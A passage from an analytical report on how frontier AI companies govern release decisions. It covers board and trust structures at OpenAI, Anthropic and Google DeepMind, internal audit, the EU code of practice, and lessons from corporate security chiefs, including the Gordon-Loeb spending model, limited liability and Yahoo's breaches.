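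Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee themselves. The agreement with the attorneys general required a second director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. In July OpenAI appointed two new directors to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer, which could also affect their judgement.

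Paul Christiano's appointment in September met the requirement. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore hear what the company's directors hear without having a duty to its shareholders. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will take no part in matters that concern OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

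### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic's independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is further from the release decision. Its few trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement announced in 2023, a special class of shares lets them choose some of Anthropic's directors, increasing over time to a majority of the board. The trustees can't halt a model themselves. If they thought a release was reckless, they could appoint different directors, who could then instruct or replace the chief executive. This might work against a gradual loss of caution over several years, but it is too slow to stop a launch that is days away.

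The trust's position is not fully secure either. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, and it may be a sensible one. But the trust could lose its power in a conflict with nearly all the shareholders, which is when its independence would matter most.

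The Responsible Scaling Officer has almost the opposite strengths. This officer decides on releases with the chief executive, receives reports that the company has broken its own policy, and must tell the board about serious breaches. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understands the models and has the standing to argue with Dario Amodei, but he also leads research and owns a stake in the company, so he is not an independent check. The policy partly accounts for this by sending complaints about the officer to the board.

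Google hasn't explained who at Google DeepMind could stop a release over a senior executive's objection. DeepMind's framework refers to governance bodies, and an earlier version named several internal councils, but it is unclear which of them, if any, has that power. DeepMind is a division of Google and has no public board of its own. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had tried for years to get a more independent legal structure from Google and failed. A safety lead there may have to persuade several committees, with no obvious place to appeal if they refuse.

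### Auditors and the European code

A company can also appoint people to check whether its safety process works, without asking them to judge any model. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed this in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Large companies commonly divide risk work into three "lines". The people who build and sell the product manage its risks day to day. Specialists, such as a safety team, advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check on both and report to the board.

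An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety rules without understanding a model as well as the researchers do. Suppose a company requires monitoring on every test, but 30% of tests run without it. An auditor who picks ten tests at random and looks for the monitoring records has a 97% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.7¹⁰). OpenAI's board might have learned about the unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face break-in from a routine audit like this, which takes a few days.

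Schuett thinks internal audit could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He acknowledges that audits slow people down, that executives can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Auditors can also check only against existing standards, so if no rule requires monitoring, they may report that a company is following all its rules even if it does no monitoring.

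The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines several of these arrangements. It is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories divide responsibility for the most serious risks into four parts. A board committee or independent body oversees the work. Executives, such as the heads of research and product, are responsible for the risks that their departments create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Internal or external auditors check how the company manages these risks. The code also asks companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

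Under the code, the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. At OpenAI, neither Mia Glaese nor the chief research officer could easily fill that role, because both are responsible for research. OpenAI may have given it to someone else, such as a legal or security executive, but it hasn't said so publicly. The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since August 2026, so it could ask OpenAI who holds the role.

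### Merging safety into research

The Next Web reported that Glaese's appointment in July 2026 was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. After dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI also dissolved a team on readiness for human-level AI in October 2024 and the Mission Alignment team, which had existed for 16 months, in February 2026. The *Financial Times* then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks.

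OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The newspaper has not withdrawn its story. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risk areas. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI self-improvement. The dispute is partly about whether people who work in several teams under one manager still count as one team.

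OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A good argument for this is that researchers who sit with the model's builders can object to a training method in March, when changing it takes a week, instead of to a finished model in June. A central team can also become a place where people file warnings and forget them. Columbia's safety staff had their own department and still added very little.

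Critics answer that a researcher who objects in June will be objecting to the boss's launch. They also worry that nobody will see the whole danger. Separate owners for biology and cybersecurity could each report a tolerable result on a plan that needs both, just as the three teams in the misuse example each reported only modest help with one step. Jain could combine their findings, so much depends on whether Jain has the time and staff. One source told the *Financial Times* of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

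OpenAI's record since the change doesn't support the most pessimistic predictions. About a week after the reported break-up, it slowed work on Astra and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But even a badly organised company would have been careful so soon after the Hugging Face break-in, so a quieter year would be a better test of the change.

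A company might want safety staff both inside its research teams and on a separate committee. Suppose the staff inside the teams learn of 90% of serious faults but raise only half of those with leadership, because the others would delay a colleague's launch. Leaders then hear about 45% of the faults from them. The committee raises 95% of the faults it learns about but learns of only 40%, so leaders hear about 38% from it. If the two groups work independently of each other, at least one of them raises 66% of the faults.

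That gain disappears if the committee gets all its information from the safety staff's reports. It then can't find the faults they kept quiet about, and the total stays at 45%, however brave its members are. The committee's independence helps only if it can learn about faults that management has not reported.

### When independence works

A committee needs its own source of information. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings helps, but executives choose most of what those meetings discuss. It would help more if the committee employed two or three people who could question testers, read incident logs and repeat a test. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion, so the Foundation can afford them. Outside evaluators could do some of this work if they reported to the committee and it decided what they looked at.

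Expertise matters too, although the bank studies differ on which kind. Ellul and Yerramilli counted financial experience on the risk committee as a strength. Aebi and his colleagues found that banks with more finance people on their boards did no better in the crisis, and sometimes did worse. People who have spent their careers in an industry may share its willingness to take risks. An AI company's committee therefore needs someone who has spent years studying how models fail, and experience running a technology company is a poor substitute.

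Moore's dismissal and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 give safety staff reason to wonder what might happen to them if they deliver an unwelcome report. No frontier AI company is known to have adopted the banking rule that only the board can approve the dismissal of the risk officer. A company could adopt it quickly. It could also give the officer a fixed term and bar them from moving straight into a product job, which would deal with the problem of promotion at HBOS. Committee members need some security too, since Kolter's fellow directors, most of whom also oversee the business, presumably decide whether he remains chair.

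Finally, the people who judge risk need a power modest enough that they can use it. In 2023 OpenAI's directors could do little to restrain Altman short of firing him, and the firing didn't last. Anthropic's trust has a similarly drastic remedy. Delaying one model by two weeks is a much smaller step, and executives who have accepted two such delays will find it harder to call a third an emergency. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to disclose when and how the committee has used its power to delay releases. The dates and reasons for the two delays would show whether the committee has ever held back a model that the company badly wanted to release.

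## How far the record of security chiefs applies to AI catastrophe

Most of the evidence on what makes executives listen comes from people who were trying to prevent data theft, bank losses or the loss of a spacecraft. This evidence may apply less well to AI catastrophes, which differ from data breaches in how often they happen, whom they harm and what the people warning about them want. Security chiefs also had to convince executives that hackers were a real threat, while several heads of AI companies already say publicly that AI could be catastrophic.

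### Breaches happen every year

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) cites an American survey in which 91% of respondents had detected a security breach in the previous twelve months. Breaches are so common that directors can soon tell whether a security chief's warnings are sound.

A safety lead can spend a whole career giving correct warnings about AI catastrophe without the record ever confirming them, because directors can learn little about the likelihood of a rare event from a decade without one. Suppose directors think a serious security breach has a yearly chance of either 30% or 3%, and consider the two figures equally likely. After ten years without a breach, they should give the higher figure only a 4% chance of being right. If they are equally unsure whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%, ten years without one should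 lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 48%. Researchers also can't compare catastrophe rates across thousands of companies, as they did with reporting lines and breaches, so advice about whom a safety lead should report to will continue to depend on evidence from other industries.

Smaller AI incidents are common enough to learn from, but they may mislead executives about the danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents per unit of AI use seem to be falling while the largest losses rise, so a board that only counts incidents could conclude that the danger is shrinking. In 2022 the typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false claims in its AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

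### What a company should spend to protect itself

A security breach mostly harms the company and its customers, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would be people with no connection to the company. In Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending, which many security economists still use, a company counts only its own losses, so it would leave out most of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

The model considers a company that wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Someone attacks with probability t, and a successful attack costs the company λ, so Gordon and Loeb define the potential loss as L = tλ. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no protection. If it spends z dollars, that probability falls to S(z, v), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company's net benefit is:

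[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. This condition is −S_z(z, v) × L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which the probability of the loss L changes with spending z.

Gordon and Loeb worked out how much a company should spend on protection for two broad classes of risk. In one, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, and in the other, S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. In both classes, the company should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of vL, the loss it would expect without extra protection. Gordon and Loeb left open whether this limit holds more generally, and later work showed that relaxing one of their conditions can raise it to 100%, so the 37% limit is best treated as a rule of thumb.

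The same model can be applied to an AI company whose new product has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, so v = 0.01. Treat the threat as certain, so that L is the whole loss, and let S = v/(αz + 1) with α = 0.1 per $1 million. The first $10 million of safeguards then halves the risk. With L in millions of dollars, the condition for the best spending gives:

z = (√(0.001 × L) − 1) / 0.1

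| | Counting only the company's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a catastrophe | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss without safeguards | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Best spending | $22 million | $306 million |
| Spending as a share of expected loss | 22% | 3% |
| Remaining chance of catastrophe | 0.32% | 0.03% |

A company that correctly judges its own interests therefore leaves the risk ten times as high as it should be. The extra $285 million of safeguards would prevent about $2.8 billion in expected harm, but the company would bear only $28 million of that harm, so a chief executive who understood these figures could still turn the safety lead down.

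The amounts are only illustrative, because Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model. They assumed that a company cares only about average losses, and a company facing ruin would probably spend more than $22 million. They also left out conflicts of interest between senior managers and the security chief. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes the loss in the model as a loss to the firm. A 2015 extension of the model added losses to outsiders.

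### Limited liability

The company in the example loses only $10 billion because that is all it is worth. When it goes bankrupt, its shareholders can lose what they invested, but limited liability normally prevents victims from claiming the shareholders' houses or savings to cover the other $990 billion of harm.

There is good evidence that companies respond to this kind of protection. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2019) compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions where parents already had strong protection. Over the next five years, the plants whose parents gained protection increased their toxic ground emissions by 5–9% relative to the others. Their output did not seem to rise, but they did less to reduce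 pollution from their production processes. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that a large clean-up bill was more likely to bankrupt.

This explanation is weaker for the largest AI companies, which are worth far more than $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion that expected a trillion-dollar catastrophe to destroy it would spend the full $306 million on safeguards. But limited liability would still matter for a larger disaster. A pandemic that cost $20 trillion would justify about $1.4 billion in safeguards, and the company would spend only $306 million. It would also spend too little if it expected to escape blame. With a 10% chance that anyone could trace the harm to its model, its expected loss from a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be $100 billion, which would justify spending only $90 million on safeguards.

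### Yahoo

In 2010 Chinese military hackers broke into Yahoo, Google and several other technology companies. Google made security a top priority and hired hundreds of engineers. Yahoo was slower to invest, according to *Defending Against Hackers Took a Back Seat at Yahoo, Insiders Say* (The New York Times, 2016), which relied on half a dozen anonymous current and former employees. They said managers often overrode the security team for fear that inconvenient protections would drive users away.

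Yahoo protected its passwords with MD5, a method described as "cryptographically broken" in a 2008 US government-funded warning. Former security staff told Reuters that Yahoo had turned down some requests, including for stronger cryptography, as too expensive, too complicated or too low a priority (Toh (2016), in *Why Yahoo’s Security Problems Are a Story of Too Little, Too Late*). Yahoo began replacing MD5 in the summer of 2013. That August, hackers stole data from more than a billion accounts, but Yahoo did not discover the theft until 2016.

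Alex Stamos became Yahoo's security chief in 2014. The New York Times' sources said that Marissa Mayer, the chief executive, denied his team money and put off intrusion-detection systems. Her team also rejected an automatic reset of every user's password because it might drive away Yahoo's shrinking number of email users. Yahoo answered that it had invested more than $250 million in security since 2012, and that it locked any account whose password it believed had been stolen.

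Late in 2014 Yahoo's security team found that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of users. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Altaba Inc., f/d/b/a Yahoo! Inc* (2018), senior managers and lawyers received the security chief's reports within days. The company told 26 users but did not disclose the theft to the public for nearly two years. Yahoo neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

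The executives who received the warning may not have understood it. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, a board committee later found that some senior executives "did not properly comprehend or investigate" what the security team knew. It also could not establish how well the evidence of the theft had been explained outside the security team. But if the employees are right that executives weighed the password reset against losing users, a lack of understanding is a poor explanation for refusing it.

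Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's main business for $4.8 billion, cut its price by $350 million after learning of the 2014 theft. That is 70 cents for each of the 500 million accounts. The SEC (2018) imposed a $35 million penalty, or 7 cents per account, for misleading investors. Losing 8% of the business over a password reset would have cost Yahoo about as much as the price cut and the penalty combined. Lawsuits later added to the bill, and Mayer lost her 2016 cash bonus, according to Fox Business' *Yahoo Finds Failures By Senior Executives in Data-Breach Response*. Even so, refusing the reset may have looked sensible to executives who counted only Yahoo's losses. An AI company has less commercial reason to protect strangers than Yahoo had to protect its own users.

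### Whether outside harm can become the company's problem

Many executives would object that companies don't ignore harm to strangers, because they would pay for it through lost customers, fines and higher insurance premiums.

Reputation is the least reliable of these. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* describes a study by Armour, Mayer and Polo of companies that British financial regulators punished between 2001 and 2011. On average, the companies' market value fell by about nine times the fine. But this happened only when the company had harmed its customers or investors, and announcements about harm to third parties had no effect. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American polluters' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties, so little of the loss could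 be reputational. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty.

None of these offences was a catastrophe. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, customers would probably be frightened and angry, partly because they could have been victims. But some might turn against every AI company, and the one responsible would then suffer only part of the reputational damage.

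Karpoff and colleagues' result is more encouraging about regulation, because it suggests that legal penalties discipline polluters even when reputation does not. But the penalties have to be large, and California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is small next to the $285 million gap in the example. Even if fines were unlimited, a company couldn't pay more than it has. Regulators can avoid that limit by requiring the safeguards before a release rather than punishing the harm afterward.

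An insurer could also act before the harm, by inspecting a company, charging more for a dangerous product or refusing to cover it. But insurance makes the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can do more good than harm when the danger is a catastrophe for people outside the company. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so this conclusion suits his employer, but he doesn't expect the market to achieve this by itself. He thinks governments would have to make insurance compulsory and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one that the AI companies own together.

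The insurance market has moved away from covering AI risks. In July, Jergler (2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude these risks from their policies (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In September, Allen (2026) proposed four government measures to strengthen the market (*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Anthropic then warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity to cover it (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). A company can also go without cover, as Yahoo did with cybersecurity insurance, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2017).

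### Chief executives who already believe it

Leaders' own values could raise spending more than insurance could. If the chief executive in the example counted each dollar of harm to strangers as ten cents of company losses, the best amount to spend would rise from $22 million to $94 million. Yahoo and Google responded very differently to the same attack in 2010, and the New York Times reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin took it as a personal affront. Google also had more money, and a former member of Yahoo's security team told Reuters that "when business is good, it's easy to do things like security."

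Human extinction would also kill the executives and everyone they know, so their private interest in preventing it is much stronger than the $10 billion example suggests. But a chief executive who thinks a rival would cause the disaster anyway can share that interest and still continue developing AI.

The law gives leaders some room to act on their values. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so the law protects a cautious chief executive better than it protects the public. Anthropic's training delay may reflect such caution, but a main purpose was to prevent the theft of its model, and a theft would hurt the company too. Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI at the same time (Sellers, *Anthropic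 slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, 2026). It would have had less reason to ask for them if it trusted every developer's values.

Public statements are also weak evidence that a chief executive will act on a particular warning. From 2014 to 2016, Yahoo told investors in its filings that it could lose users and money if a breach occurred. It described a breach only as a possibility, although its managers had already received reports of one. Warning of an AI catastrophe in a prospectus similarly protects a company from investors who might later say they weren't told. Safety leads can probably spend less time than early security chiefs did convincing executives that the danger exists, but they still have to show which product creates it and what should happen before the launch.

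### Asking for a delay

Security chiefs mostly ask for money, which a chief executive can grant in part, whereas a safety lead may ask the company to withhold its most important product. Gordon and Loeb assume in their model that a company can buy protection in small amounts, but they note that if protection also has a large fixed cost, the company may do better to buy none.

A delay is a fixed cost of this kind. In the example, the company gains about $47 million overall from spending $22 million on safeguards. If installing them also meant a launch delay that cost more than $47 million, a company that counted only its own losses would launch without them. Once everyone's losses are counted, the safeguards would be worth having even if the delay cost $9 billion. The company's interests therefore differ from everyone else's much more over delays than over budgets, and leaders who approve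 all of a safety lead's budget requests may still refuse a delay.

Security chiefs sometimes ask for things that hurt the product. Yahoo's proposed password reset would have cost little to carry out, but executives reportedly refused it because they worried about how users would react. The proposal was closer to a request for a delay than an ordinary budget request is, and the case turned out badly.

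### Which lessons carry over

The lessons that apply best to AI catastrophe are about how information moves inside a company. Managers soften bad news whether the victims would be customers or strangers, so a safety lead still needs a route to the board that managers can't block. Equifax's experience also applies, since a warning about a model achieves little if nobody has the authority to fix the problem. People at an AI company are also likely to misread near misses, much as participants did in the experiments on space missions.

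Security chiefs' practice of quantifying risk still applies to AI catastrophe, but a safety lead should give directors two loss figures, one for the company and one for everyone, to show how much risk they are accepting on behalf of people who have no vote. In the example, a board that saw only the company's figure would approve $22 million and believe it had done enough. An AI scenario exercise should likewise follow what happens to people outside the company, whereas a breach exercise can end with the company's recovery.

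AI safety teams can rely less than security chiefs could on a frightening incident to persuade leaders to pay for safety. After the Target breach, executives at other companies could easily imagine thieves stealing their own customers' card numbers. But if a rival's model harms strangers and the rival's sales hold up, AI leaders may conclude that such harm does little damage to the business. Outside pressure therefore matters more for AI safety teams than it did for most security chiefs.

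The objections that senior NASA staff recorded before Discovery's launch in 2006 are a more useful precedent for a request to withhold a model than anything in the record of security chiefs. A safety lead can ask to have objections recorded in the same way, even at a company that would gain financially from releasing the model.
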